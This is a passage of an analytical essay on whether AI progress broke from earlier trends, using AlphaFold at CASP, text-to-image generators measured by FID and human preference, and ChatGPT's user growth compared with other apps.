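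Other groups' best predictions in 2020 were substantially more accurate than the best of 2018. Automatic servers, some of them open to the public, had roughly matched the best results of 2018. DeepMind did not enter a server, so this progress came from other groups, though they had learned from AlphaFold 1. According to AlQuraishi, DeepMind's two talks in 2018 had given enough detail for many groups to reproduce its results right away. The rest of the field thus took about two years to absorb the advances in AlphaFold 1, and was by then well behind AlphaFold 2.

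Some of AlphaFold 2's worst scores may not reflect mistakes in the prediction. Two of the lowest were for proteins that laboratories had measured by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which observes proteins in solution. One moves between several shapes. For the other, the best predictions fitted the raw measurements better than the published structure did. A third low score was for one piece of a bacterial flagellum. The shape of that piece depends heavily on neighbouring pieces that the contestants were not told about. Laboratories also tend to have poorer data for free-modelling targets. Part of the gap between 87.0 and 100 is therefore probably experimental error, and further progress on single proteins would have been hard to see in this series.

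### Co-evolution and AlphaFold 1

The information behind these gains came from evolution. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein and a mutation makes one of them larger, a second mutation that makes the other smaller can restore the fit. Positions that touch therefore tend to change together. A program can line up the sequences of many related proteins (a multiple sequence alignment) and look for pairs of positions that vary together, without knowing the shape of any of those proteins.

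Attempts in the 1990s to predict which amino acids were in contact (usually defined as less than 8 ångströms apart) failed because their statistical models were too simple. Several academic groups found better methods in the early 2010s. Other software then searched for a shape that satisfied the predicted contacts. The contact prediction methods need many related sequences, and most free-modelling targets in 2014 had few. AlQuraishi says this is why scores barely changed that year and rose substantially in 2016.

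In 2016, Jinbo Xu's group used deep convolutional networks to predict contacts more accurately from raw co-evolution signals. These were residual networks, the design that had won the ImageNet contest the year before. Earlier methods had judged pairs of positions more or less separately, but a network could use patterns across the whole table of pairs.

AlphaFold 1 predicted distances instead of contacts. For each pair of amino acids, its network gave a probability for every range of distances. DeepMind turned these probabilities into a smooth function that was lowest when the distances were most plausible, then adjusted the protein's shape step by step to lower the function's value. Xu had independently switched to distances and published a preprint a few weeks before the 2018 results, but his method kept only the most likely distance for each pair. The runner-up, Yang Zhang's group, still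 used contacts and compensated with better folding software.

AlQuraishi thought that academics might have combined Xu's and Zhang's strengths by 2020. AlphaFold 1 in effect combined them already, which helps explain why it made nearly two rounds' progress in one. He credited about half of its improvement to simple new ideas and half to the network's engineering. He also noted that the advance from 2014 to 2016 had been about as large but had produced hardly any headlines.

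### What changed in AlphaFold 2

DeepMind replaced the system almost completely for 2020. AlphaFold 1 and its rivals had first reduced each alignment to statistics about pairs of positions, which discarded information. AlphaFold 2 works on the aligned sequences directly. It uses attention, an operation that calculates how much weight to give each part of the input and is central to transformers such as GPT-3. The main network, called Evoformer, repeatedly updates its representation of the alignment and a table of relations between pairs of amino acids, so that information from each can correct the other.

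A second network, the structure module, turns the result into positions for all the atoms. It treats a protein the same way however the protein is rotated or placed, so it does not have to learn each orientation. The program then feeds its prediction back into the network several times to refine it, and estimates how accurate each part of the structure is.

DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 end to end, so every part learned from the error in the final structure. AlphaFold 1's network had learned only to predict distances, and a separate procedure built the shape. Distances predicted one pair at a time can contradict each other, so that no three-dimensional object fits them all. AlQuraishi had built an end-to-end system before 2018, and so had John Ingraham and colleagues. Neither system was competitive, and AlQuraishi thinks giving them so little evolutionary information may have been a mistake.

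Some problems during the contest showed how much AlphaFold 2 still relied on related sequences. One target was a section of a large viral enzyme. When DeepMind searched for relatives of that section alone, it found very few, and the prediction scored 16.6, no better than a random one. A search with the enzyme's full sequence of 2,180 amino acids found more, and using the relevant part of that alignment raised the score to 76.2. The same method raised another section's score from 44.0 to 89.0. Jumper and colleagues regard about 30 related sequences as enough for a good prediction.

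Templates seem to have mattered less, at least when the alignment was large. For a transporter protein that switches between two shapes, DeepMind tried to get AlphaFold 2 to predict the second shape by supplying only templates in that shape. The prediction changed little until the researchers removed the alignment.

Human intervention explains little of the result. DeepMind entered the category that allows it, but staff intervened on only a few targets. They also improved the program during the contest. On nine sections of the large enzyme, the final version averaged 86.5 without intervention, while the predictions DeepMind had submitted with intervention averaged 85.4.

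It is harder to judge how much of the improvement came from extra compute. AlQuraishi reports that DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on about 128 TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, for several weeks. He calls this a lot by academic standards but unsurprising for such a problem. No one had published a scaling law for protein structure prediction like the one for GPT-3, so we cannot calculate what AlphaFold 1's design would have achieved with the same compute. Growth in data is an unlikely explanation, because laboratories were not adding new structures at an increasing rate. The new design was probably the main cause, since it changed how the program used evolutionary data that rivals also had.

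### The ImageNet comparison

AlQuraishi disagrees with some commentators who called AlphaFold 2 the "ImageNet moment" of protein science. AlexNet mattered because it showed a whole field that deep learning worked, and he credits Xu's 2016 paper with doing that for protein prediction. He considers AlexNet's advance incremental next to AlphaFold 2's, which he likens to reaching the ImageNet accuracy of 2020 in 2012.

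His point about Xu fits the record, but the second comparison seems too strong. AlphaFold 2 reduced the free-modelling shortfall by 68%, from about 41 points to 13. The same percentage cut to the winning ImageNet error of 2011 would have brought it from 25.8% to about 8.2%, and the winning error fell below that level between 2013 and 2014. By the start of 2021, AI Index's lowest error for a system without extra training data was 2.1%, which is 92% below the 2011 winner's.

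AlphaFold 2 reduced the shortfall in GDT_TS by an average of 0.83 halvings a year over two years. ImageNet winners reduced top-5 error by 0.73 halvings a year between 2012 and 2015. The two metrics measure different things, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that protein prediction improved about as fast as image recognition had just after AlexNet. AlphaFold 2 stands out more for its final accuracy, which was high enough that predictions could replace some experiments.

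### What forecasters expected

AlQuraishi's forecasts are a good test of expert opinion because he followed the contest closely and had measured its trend. In 2018 he wrote that if the trend continued, the problem of predicting overall shape might be solved in four years, with a mean score of about 85 on free-modelling targets. He added that he saw no real reason to believe the trend would continue without new ideas. AlphaFold 2 reached a median of 87.0 in two years.

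His forecast for fine detail was much less accurate. In 2020 he recalled thinking in 2018 that scores above 90 for most targets would not come until the late 2020s, which would make AlphaFold 2 seven to nine years early. He had not written this forecast down, but he had little reason to exaggerate his own mistake. He adds that he might even have said such accuracy was impossible without simulating the physics of the atoms.

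The organisers had similarly assumed that atomic accuracy would require physics or something like it, so in 2008 they added a category for refining rough predictions. Kryshtafovych and colleagues write that the 2020 results suggest this assumption was wrong. No refined prediction came close to the accuracy that AlphaFold 2 achieved directly.

Extrapolating in a straight line would have done better than this expert judgement. Extending the gain from 2016 to 2018 gives a score of 78 for free modelling in 2020 and 87 at the end of 2021. Before the results were public, AlQuraishi heard that DeepMind would declare the problem solved, and he guessed a median of about 80. The actual overall median was 92.4, and he wrote that he had never expected to see such a rapid scientific advance. He seems to have been surprised mainly because he expected the last 20 points to be the hardest, which was reasonable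 and could not have been tested by extrapolating the scores.

His forecast was fairly good for the field without DeepMind. In 2018 he had expected a typical error of 4 ångströms by 2022, and he judged that the second-best group of 2020 was about on course for that. AlphaFold 2's typical error was 1.6 ångströms.

Metaculus forecasters expected a breakthrough, but probably not so soon. From early 2019, they put the chance of one by 2031 at more than 80%. If they thought it equally likely in every remaining year, that implies roughly a one-in-four chance by the end of 2020. AlphaFold 2 did not meet the question's strict definition of a breakthrough, so it is not an exact test of their timing.

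Forecasters were later too confident that a company owned by Alphabet, DeepMind's parent, would win the 2022 contest. The community forecast on Metaculus' *Will an Alphabet company win the general category for protein structure prediction* (2021) was 90%, but the question resolved to no.

### After 2020

The break in single-protein prediction led within two years to another in predicting complexes, which are groups of proteins that fit together. Progress on complexes had been small in 2020, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues expected better results in the next round because groups could start from more accurate models of single proteins and were beginning to apply deep learning to the whole complex. Proteopedia's *Theoretical models* reports that the success rate for overall fold and contact surfaces rose from 31% in 2020 to 90% in 2022. It attributes most of the gain to groups that built AF2-Multimer,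 DeepMind's version of AlphaFold 2 for complexes, into their own software.

Some structures were still hard to predict. For one large protein with several domains, the best score in 2022 was only 24. Predictions of side chains, the parts of amino acids that stick out from the backbone, were also much less accurate than predictions of the backbone.

Progress then slowed, at least by the contest's measures. The organisers describe "enormous jumps" in 2020 and 2022 but say that the 2024 results suggest a plateau (CASP, 2026). *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* calls fold prediction for single domains nearly solved, since at least one group found the right fold for every target in 2024. DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 came out during the 2024 round, and many groups used it.

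The plateau also reflects real limits outside that category. The organisers call antibody-target complexes a major area of failure for current deep learning. They found that deep learning was usually no better than older methods for RNA and DNA in 2024, and that both approaches failed badly without a similar known structure. These areas have less of the data that made AlphaFold 2 possible. For example, related sequences carry less information about how an antibody binds its target, because the two have not evolved together over long periods.

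The 2026 round, CASP17, therefore concentrated on the weak areas. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, written for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Mao and Yang (2026) report that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin won several first places, including in single proteins and immune complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs and selects the best of their candidate structures. The report relies on the team's own account and gives ranks without accuracy scores, so it does not show whether the plateau has ended.

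## Text-to-image generation, 2021–2022

Text-to-image generators improved so much between early 2021 and mid-2022 that people sometimes judged a generated image more realistic than a real photograph. Unlike protein prediction, the field had no contest with independent assessors, so each research group calculated its own results. The usual score was also a poor guide to how good the images looked.

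### How the programs make an image

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator learns to tell generated images from real photographs, while the generator learns to make images that the discriminator classifies as real. In a text-to-image GAN, both networks also receive the caption, so an image has to look real and match the caption. After training, the generator makes each image in a single pass. *Cross-Modal Contrastive Learning for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhang, Koh et al., 2021) describes XMC-GAN, a Google model of this type. Its training also rewarded matches between image and caption, and between parts of an image and individual words.

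A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise in many small steps. To prepare the training data, a program takes a real image and repeatedly adds random noise:

> noisier image = √α × image + √(1 − α) × random noise

Because α is slightly below 1, each step fades the image a little, until only noise remains. The network receives a noisy image with its caption and learns to predict the noise. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes some of the noise that the network predicts. *GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021) describes an OpenAI model that typically took 150 steps to make an image 64 pixels wide. A second diffusion model then enlarged it to 256 pixels. The whole process took 15 seconds on one graphics card, much longer than a GAN needs.

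A diffusion model that is only given the caption tends to follow it loosely, so developers strengthen the caption's influence. One way is to use CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained on captioned images. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a caption. Training makes the lists similar when the image and caption belong together, so CLIP can score how well they match. At each step of generation, the program can adjust the image slightly to raise this score.

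Classifier-free guidance strengthens the caption without a second model. OpenAI replaced a fifth of the captions with blanks in a final stage of GLIDE's training, so the network learned to predict noise with or without a caption. During generation, the program makes both predictions and exaggerates the difference:

> guided prediction = prediction without caption + s × (prediction with caption − prediction without caption)

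If the predictions for one pixel are 0.2 without the caption and 0.3 with it, s = 3 gives 0.5. Setting s to 1 gives 0.3, the same as the prediction with the caption. Larger values make the images fit the caption better but also make them more alike.

OpenAI announced the first DALL-E in early 2021. It was autoregressive, meaning that it generated images one token at a time, unlike GANs and diffusion models. In *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*, Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues (2021) compressed each image into 1,024 tokens and trained a transformer with 12 billion parameters to continue a caption with image tokens, much as GPT-3 continues a text with words. DALL-E usually made 512 images for each caption, and CLIP selected the best.

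### The FID record

Researchers usually tested these systems on MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with five short captions each. The system drew images for 30,000 of the captions, and a program compared them with the real photographs. The main measure was the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when the two sets are more alike. An image classifier called Inception first turns every image into a list of numbers, its features. FID then treats the features of each set as a normal distribution and calculates the distance between the two distributions:

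> FID = |m₁ − m₂|² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

m₁ and m₂ are the average features of the real and the generated images. C₁ and C₂ are their covariance matrices, which describe how much the features vary and how they vary together, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With one feature, FID is the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the feature has an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 2 in the real images, and 4 and 1.5 in the generated ones, FID is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. A system that produces the same convincing image every time scores badly, because its features hardly vary.

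Most of the scores below come from a table in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022), which introduced DALL-E 2. The score for Google's Imagen comes from *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022), and the score for Google's Parti comes from *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2022). The dates are those of the papers.

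| System | Date | Method | FID, trained on COCO | FID, not trained on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnGAN | November 2017 | GAN | 35.49 | – |
| DM-GAN | April 2019 | GAN | 32.64 | – |
| DF-GAN | August 2020 | GAN | 21.42 | – |
| XMC-GAN | January 2021 | GAN | 9.33 | – |
| DALL-E | February 2021 | Autoregressive | – | about 28 |
| LAFITE | November 2021 | GAN | 8.12 | 26.94 |
| GLIDE | December 2021 | Diffusion | – | 12.24 |
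| Make-A-Scene | March 2022 | Autoregressive | 7.55 | – |
| DALL-E 2 | April 2022 | Diffusion | – | 10.39 |
| Imagen | May 2022 | Diffusion | – | 7.27 |
| Parti | June 2022 | Autoregressive | 3.22 | 7.23 |

The switch to diffusion produced no jump in the best scores. XMC-GAN reached 9.33 in January 2021, and the diffusion models GLIDE and DALL-E 2, which came more than ten months later, both scored worse. Imagen was the first diffusion model in the table to set an overall record, and it beat Make-A-Scene by only 0.28 points.

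The series contains jumps, but the two jumps among systems trained on COCO came from a GAN and an autoregressive model. The table compares each jump with how quickly the earlier scores in its column improved.

| Jump | Earlier pace, points a year | Years early, in points | Years early, in halvings |
|---|---|---|---|
| XMC-GAN, trained on COCO | 5.1 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| Parti, trained on COCO | 1.5 | 2.6 | 4.4 |
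| GLIDE, not trained on COCO | 1.4 | 10.3 | 15.2 |

XMC-GAN looks like a one-off jump. The best COCO-trained score was halving about every 3.8 years before it, and continued at the same rate for the next 14 months. Parti then made a jump of similar size.

XMC-GAN's lead depends somewhat on whose figures are used. Zhang and colleagues list OP-GAN as the previous best, at 24.70, and do not list DF-GAN. They also give lower scores for AttnGAN (33.10) and DM-GAN (27.34). With their figures and OP-GAN dated to 2020, XMC-GAN was 3 to 5.5 years early when measured in points, depending on the month chosen, which is still well short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

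GLIDE passes the threshold, but the estimate of how many years early it was is almost meaningless because the baseline is the gap between DALL-E's "about 28" and LAFITE's 26.94. GLIDE was 20 years early if DALL-E's exact score was 27.5, but seven years early if it was 28.5. Saharia and colleagues list DALL-E at 17.89, which would make LAFITE worse than its predecessor and leave no progress to extrapolate. Neither DALL-E score fits well with OpenAI's original report, which placed DALL-E within two points of the best earlier system tested. Those earlier systems included DF-GAN, whose listed score is 21.42.

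The two columns of FID scores also can't be combined into one series, because training on COCO makes the test far easier. LAFITE scored 8.12 with that training and 26.94 without it. Among systems not trained on COCO, FID halved about 1.5 times a year from DALL-E to Parti, or once a year if 17.89 is the right starting point. That is roughly four to five and a half times the pace of the GANs before 2021. This suggests unusually fast progress, but the column has no entries before DALL-E, so it can't show that the pace changed.

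### Why researchers distrust FID

FID compares sets of images, so it does not measure whether each image fits its caption. It also relies on features from Inception, a network trained to classify photographs, and these features may miss things that people notice. Treating the features as normally distributed adds another source of error.

Developers also get their best FID scores with guidance settings that people do not prefer. Nichol and colleagues reported GLIDE's FID with a guidance value of 1.5, because that gave the lowest score, but used 3.0 for comparisons by human judges, who preferred it. The reported scores for DALL-E 2 and Imagen used values of 1.25 and 1.35. The published scores were therefore measured on images made with weaker guidance than the developers would normally use when trying to appeal to people.

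FID can give too much weight to fine texture. DALL-E's compression discarded small details, and when OpenAI slightly blurred the real photographs and every system's images, DALL-E went from behind its rivals to about six points ahead. Very low scores are also hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues report an FID of 6.09 for real images, nearly twice Parti's 3.22. Either the two groups calculated the score differently or, strangely for a measure of realism, Parti's images were closer to the test photographs than other real photographs were.

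Automatic scores for caption matching have similar problems. Guiding GLIDE with CLIP raised its CLIP score much more than classifier-free guidance did, but human evaluators thought the classifier-free images matched the captions better. Nichol and colleagues suspect that CLIP guidance was exploiting flaws in CLIP.

### What people preferred

Human comparisons show a much larger leap than FID. Ramesh and colleagues showed five people pairs of images by DALL-E and DF-GAN. The majority found DALL-E's image more realistic for 90.0% of captions and a better match for 93.3%, although by OpenAI's figures its FID was no better than DF-GAN's. Majority voting exaggerates the gap, however. If each person had independently preferred DALL-E 75% of the time, it would have won about 90% of the majority votes.

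Human judges who ranked XMC-GAN's images against those of three other recent GANs also put XMC-GAN first for realism 77.3% of the time. The runner-up, OP-GAN, was ranked first 9.9% of the time. XMC-GAN and DALL-E appeared a month apart, and neither paper compared the two.

GLIDE then clearly beat DALL-E. The percentages below count a tie as half a win and use the DALL-E setting that was generally harder to beat.

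| Comparison | GLIDE preferred for realism, % | GLIDE preferred for caption match, % |
|---|---|---|
| One image from each system | 84 | 80 |
| CLIP picks DALL-E's best image | 87 | 69 |
| CLIP picks DALL-E's best image, and GLIDE's image goes through DALL-E's compression | 66 | 61 |

DALL-E 2, which made the technology famous, improved on GLIDE in variety but not in realism. In tests by Ramesh and colleagues, people preferred its images to GLIDE's 70.5% of the time for variety, 48.9% for realism and 45.3% for caption match. Imagen came closer to photographs. If its pictures were indistinguishable from real photographs, judges comparing the two would choose Imagen's as more realistic 50% of the time. They did so 39.5% of the time, and 43.9% when the captions did not mention people.

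These tests show large gains from DF-GAN to DALL-E and from DALL-E to GLIDE, both within 16 months. The gains can't be converted into years of earlier progress, because nobody ran the same comparison on a long series of earlier systems.

The range of possible prompts grew even more than realism did. Zhang and colleagues write that earlier GANs made good images of birds or flowers but struggled with scenes containing many objects. DALL-E could attempt prompts unlike anything in a collection of photographs, such as a tapir made of accordion, but it was unreliable. Given a prompt for a baby hedgehog in a Christmas sweater walking a dog, it sometimes put the sweater on both animals. It also did much worse than specialised systems on a standard set of bird pictures, with an FID almost 40 points higher than the best.

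No benchmark tracked this wider range from the start, so a break in generality is plausible but has not been measured. Google introduced DrawBench, with 200 prompts in 11 categories, alongside Imagen in May 2022, and PartiPrompts, with more than 1,600 prompts, a month later.

Most people saw none of this progress until 2022, when a year and a half of it reached them almost at once. OpenAI withheld the full GLIDE model and released a smaller one trained without pictures of people. It opened a limited preview of DALL-E 2 in April 2022. Midjourney opened to the public that July, and Stable Diffusion, which people could run on their own computers, followed in August.

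### Data, compute and method

Text-to-image systems came to handle a wider range of prompts mainly because they were trained on web data. XMC-GAN was trained on about 82,000 COCO photographs and DALL-E on 250 million captioned images, about 3,000 times as many. DALL-E was also a very large model, so this comparison does not separate the effect of data from that of compute. But text-to-image systems could handle almost any prompt before they adopted diffusion.

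A small experiment with GLIDE gives more direct evidence that training data mattered. OpenAI trained two versions with 300 million parameters each, one on its full dataset and one on a filtered set. Both often made realistic images, but the version trained on the full dataset was much better at unusual combinations, such as a hedgehog using a calculator. The full-sized model, with 3.5 billion parameters in its main part, was moderately better than the small version trained on the full dataset. Its Elo rating for realism was 105 points higher, which corresponds to winning about 65% of comparisons.

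The gain from DALL-E to GLIDE came mostly from better methods. GLIDE used the same data and roughly the same training compute, and its main model had less than a third as many parameters. A trend adjusted for these inputs would have predicted little improvement beyond the contribution of better methods.

Diffusion itself explains only part of GLIDE's advantage over DALL-E. Sending GLIDE's images through DALL-E's compression cut its win rate for realism from 87% to 66%, so more than half of its margin above 50% came from sharper images. Guidance also raised GLIDE's Elo rating by 171 points for realism and 217 for caption match. If ratings from separate tests can be combined, GLIDE without guidance would have beaten DALL-E about 71% of the time for realism but only 39% for caption match.

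Parti showed that diffusion was not essential. It was autoregressive, like DALL-E, but had 20 billion parameters, better image compression, and classifier-free guidance. Its FID of 7.23 was almost the same as Imagen's 7.27. Image quality improved consistently as Yu and colleagues enlarged the model from 350 million parameters. GigaGAN, a much larger GAN from 2023, also reached competitive scores. Diffusion models, autoregressive models and GANs thus all reached similar FID scores once developers had enough data and compute, though diffusion models did so early and while fairly small.

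Progress in language models also helped. Imagen used T5-XXL, a Google language model trained only on text, to interpret captions. Saharia and colleagues found that enlarging this language model improved the images much more than enlarging the diffusion model. T5-XXL and CLIP performed about equally well on COCO, but people preferred T5-XXL's results on DrawBench's harder prompts. CLIP models were growing too. According to *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, DALL-E 2's CLIP model was trained on roughly 650 million captioned images.

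Someone following image generation without text would have had some warning. Nichol and colleagues write that models from 2018 and 2019 could already produce photorealistic images without a written prompt, and that people sometimes could not tell them from photographs. Diffusion models dated from 2015 and had set records on several image benchmarks by 2021, which Nichol and colleagues credit to work by Ho, Jain and Abbeel in 2020 and by Dhariwal and Nichol, two of GLIDE's developers, in 2021. GLIDE combined diffusion with DALL-E's ability to handle free-form prompts. This step was foreseeable, but it was hard to tell from the FID scores how good the images would look.

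### A bet on composition

DALL-E 2 often confused which property belonged to which object. It struggled more than GLIDE with the prompt "a red cube on top of a blue cube", and Ramesh and colleagues suspected that CLIP's summary of an image did not record which colour went with which cube. In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander predicted that a few months of research would fix such problems, as he recalls in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. A commenter, Vitor, replied that the problem seemed "AI-complete", meaning as hard as human-level AI. *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, on the same blog, quotes the exchange.

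They bet $100 on five prompts, including an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat. Alexander would win if, by June 2025, a model drew at least three of the five correctly, with ten attempts at each. Allowing ten attempts makes the test generous, because a model that gets a prompt right only 7% of the time has about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

In September 2022, Alexander claimed he had won the bet, based on images from Imagen. Surge AI, a company that labels data for AI developers, evaluated the results and disagreed. Its January 2024 post, *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, reports that the two newer systems also fell short. On Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), 85 forecasters put the chance of a win during 2023 at 90%, but the question resolved to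 no.

About two and a half years into the bet, a user of the forum LessWrong tested Google's Imagen 3 and judged that it had drawn four of the five prompts correctly (*Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*). Alexander (2025) dates the definitive win to ChatGPT 4o in June 2025, at the end of the three years. After the surprise of 2022, outsiders erred in both directions. Alexander was right about the direction and the deadline, but his original forecast of a few months was far too optimistic. Vitor's doubts were too strong, unless one thinks that ChatGPT 4o had human-level intelligence.

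The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of claims about AI, accepts that Alexander won on the agreed terms, but in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* he disputes that the win shows AI has mastered composition, the ability to build a whole correctly from its parts. The lenient rules support his objection, since a system could win while getting most of its images wrong. Newer systems can handle harder scenes. In April 2026, Willison (2026) posted an image by ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a horse rides an astronaut, who rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle while a police car chases it. But one image does not show how often the system succeeds, which is part of what Marcus and Alexander disagree about.

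## ChatGPT's user growth, from 2022

ChatGPT is famous mainly for how quickly people started using it. OpenAI released the chatbot as a free website on 30 November 2022, and two months later journalists reported that it had 100 million users and had grown faster than any other consumer app. The trend in this case is adoption, and the size of any break in it depends on who counts as a user.

There are four common ways to count users. Sign-ups (or downloads, for an app) include everyone who ever joined, including those who never came back. Monthly visitors are the browsers or devices that opened a website during a month, so a person with a phone and a laptop may count twice. Weekly active users are people who used the product in the past seven days, which is usually a smaller number. Surveys ask a sample of people whether they use a technology, and also cover rival products.

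### The estimate of 100 million

The claim that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months comes from analysts at the Swiss bank UBS. Hu (2023) reported their estimate for Reuters in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*, adding that TikTok had taken about nine months to reach the same number and Instagram two and a half years. UBS based its figure on web traffic estimates from the analytics firm Similarweb, not on a count from OpenAI. The analysts were cautious, saying that they could not recall a faster rise in 20 years of following the internet.

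The UBS figure was higher than 100 million. Wodecki (2023), in *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says*, reports it as 123 million unique visitors in January, up 116% from December, with about 13 million a day by 28 January. That growth implies about 57 million visitors in December, matching the figure in Gizmodo's report. Similarweb separately put the total since launch at 266 million.

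Two people who had seen OpenAI's internal figures said that ChatGPT had more than 30 million users after two months and about five million visits a day, according to a news story that Willison quotes in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*. Willison trusts this more than the 100 million figure, because Similarweb bases its estimates partly on data from browser extensions.

Different definitions could explain the gap between 30 million users and 123 million visitors, because many visitors may have left without asking anything, especially since the servers were often too busy to let them in. But they can't explain why the insiders reported fewer daily visits than Similarweb's estimate of daily visitors, since each visitor makes at least one visit. Either Similarweb's daily estimate was at least 2.6 times too high or the insiders' figure was too low. The insiders were anonymous, but they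 had access to real counts, so the 100 million is probably an overestimate.

The other famous figure, a million users in five days, comes from a tweet by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Korzekwa (2023), in *How popular is ChatGPT?*, an AI Impacts check of the claims about record growth, found no other source for it. Korzekwa saw no strong reason to doubt the figure, but noted that Altman had an incentive to promote the product.

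### Other products that grew quickly

The table combines Korzekwa's figures with the two from Reuters for TikTok and Threads, Meta's rival to Twitter.

| Product | Launch | What the figure counts | Days to 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | February 2004 | Users announced by the company | 1,608 |
| Twitter | July 2006 | Monthly users | 1,903 |
| Instagram | October 2010 | Users announced by the company | 854 |
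| Pokémon Go | July 2016 | Downloads | 27 |
| TikTok | September 2017 | Users | about 274 |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | Estimated monthly visitors | 61 |
| Threads | July 2023 | Sign-ups | 5 |

If downloads count as users, Pokémon Go reached 100 million faster than ChatGPT did. The game, in which players walk around to find virtual creatures, passed 100 million installs on 2 August 2016, according to Android Authority. It had launched less than four weeks earlier and had not yet come out in many countries.

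A game can have more downloads than monthly players, but the difference is probably too small to put ChatGPT ahead of Pokémon Go. Guinness World Records' *Most downloaded mobile game in its first month* lists 130 million downloads for Pokémon Go by 6 August. UBS estimated that ChatGPT had about 57 million visitors in its first full month. If that estimate was right, ChatGPT would have been ahead only if fewer than 44% of Pokémon Go's downloads led to somebody playing the game.

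Threads grew even faster than ChatGPT, reaching 100 million sign-ups within five days, according to Reuters' *Meta's Twitter rival Threads surges to 100 million users faster than ChatGPT* (2023). But Meta also owns Instagram, whose users could join Threads with their existing accounts, so Threads' growth reflects Instagram's size more than how quickly a new product can spread.

The older figures have problems too. Facebook's count starts when only Harvard students could join, which makes its growth look slow. TikTok's count leaves out the Chinese version of the app. *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*, a comparison of apps and AI assistants by The News in Data, notes that the early figures for Facebook and Instagram were company announcements of "active users" or registrations, not formal monthly counts.

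### A trend towards faster adoption

The time to reach 100 million users was already falling before ChatGPT, from 1,608 days for Facebook to 854 for Instagram and about 274 for TikTok. From TikTok to ChatGPT, it fell by 2.17 halvings in 5.2 years, using the same measure as for the error rates of image classifiers. The table shows how early this drop came compared with two versions of the earlier trend. The last column replaces UBS's estimate with the insiders' 30 million users and assumes that the number then doubled every month, close to the pace UBS had estimated. On those assumptions, ChatGPT would have reached 100 million users after about 114 days.

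| Earlier trend | Halvings a year | Years early at 61 days | Years early at 114 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook to TikTok | 0.188 | 6.3 | 1.5 |
| Instagram to TikTok | 0.236 | 4.0 | 0.2 |

ChatGPT was four to six years ahead of the trend if UBS was right, and close to it if the insiders were right. Neither result reaches AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. If growth slowed after January, as is likely after monthly doubling, ChatGPT may even have been behind the trend. The exact figures mean little because the trend is based on two or three hand-picked successes.

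Pokémon Go was much further from the trend than ChatGPT was. The Christian Science Monitor's *Pokémon Go downloads reach 75 million, smashing all records* reports that it reached 50 million downloads in 19 days, while the next-fastest games had needed 77 and 81 days. If the trend includes Pokémon Go, ChatGPT was slower than a record set more than six years earlier.

The time taken to reach a billion users provides a second test. The News in Data calculates that Facebook took 103 months from launch, Instagram 92, TikTok 49 and ChatGPT 44. ChatGPT was the fastest of these but slower than the earlier trend, which, extended in the same way, gives 31 to 37 months for a product launched in late 2022. ChatGPT's figure is for weekly users and the others are for monthly users, but this accounts for little of the delay, because the analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT had a billion monthly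 users in May 2026, about 42 months after launch, according to Gulf News' *ChatGPT app hits 1 billion monthly active users in record time*. Two rival assistants reached a billion monthly users sooner by their owners' counts, Meta AI in 20 months and Google's Gemini in about 41. Both companies had put their assistants in apps and phones that billions of people already used.

Growth in the number of people online explains only part of the trend. Korzekwa divided each product's users by the number of internet users at the time, and newer products still tended to start faster. One likely reason is that social networks make it easier to tell others about a new app. After this adjustment, Pokémon Go was still well ahead of ChatGPT, which was well ahead of the older services.

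ChatGPT also differed from these products in ways that could have sped up or slowed its growth. People could use it in a browser without installing anything or paying, although they had to create an account. But social networks grow partly because each new member gives their friends a reason to join, and ChatGPT had no such feature. It also had no advance publicity. Korzekwa found months of press excitement before Pokémon Go's release, but no article that mentioned ChatGPT before its launch.

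The net effect of these differences is unclear because the comparison contains no other free website from the 2020s. Facebook and Twitter began as websites, but when far fewer people were online. ChatGPT's lack of publicity and of a network of friends is a good reason to consider its start unusual. Korzekwa also calls it an outlier but rejects the claim that it set an outright record. The evidence for a large break from the trend is much weaker than the evidence for an unusual start.

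### Weekly users since November 2023

OpenAI's own figures show later growth more clearly. The company announced 100 million weekly users in November 2023, almost a year after launch. Most of the figures below come from a list in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Intervals are rounded to the nearest half month, and growth rates are compound rates.

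| Period | Weekly users, millions | Months | Added per month, millions | Growth per month, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 to August 2024 | 100 to 200 | 10 | 10 | 7.2 |
| August 2024 to March 2025 | 200 to 500 | 7 | 43 | 14.0 |
| March to early August 2025 | 500 to 700 | 4 | 50 | 8.8 |
| August to October 2025 | 700 to 800 | 2 | 50 | 6.9 |
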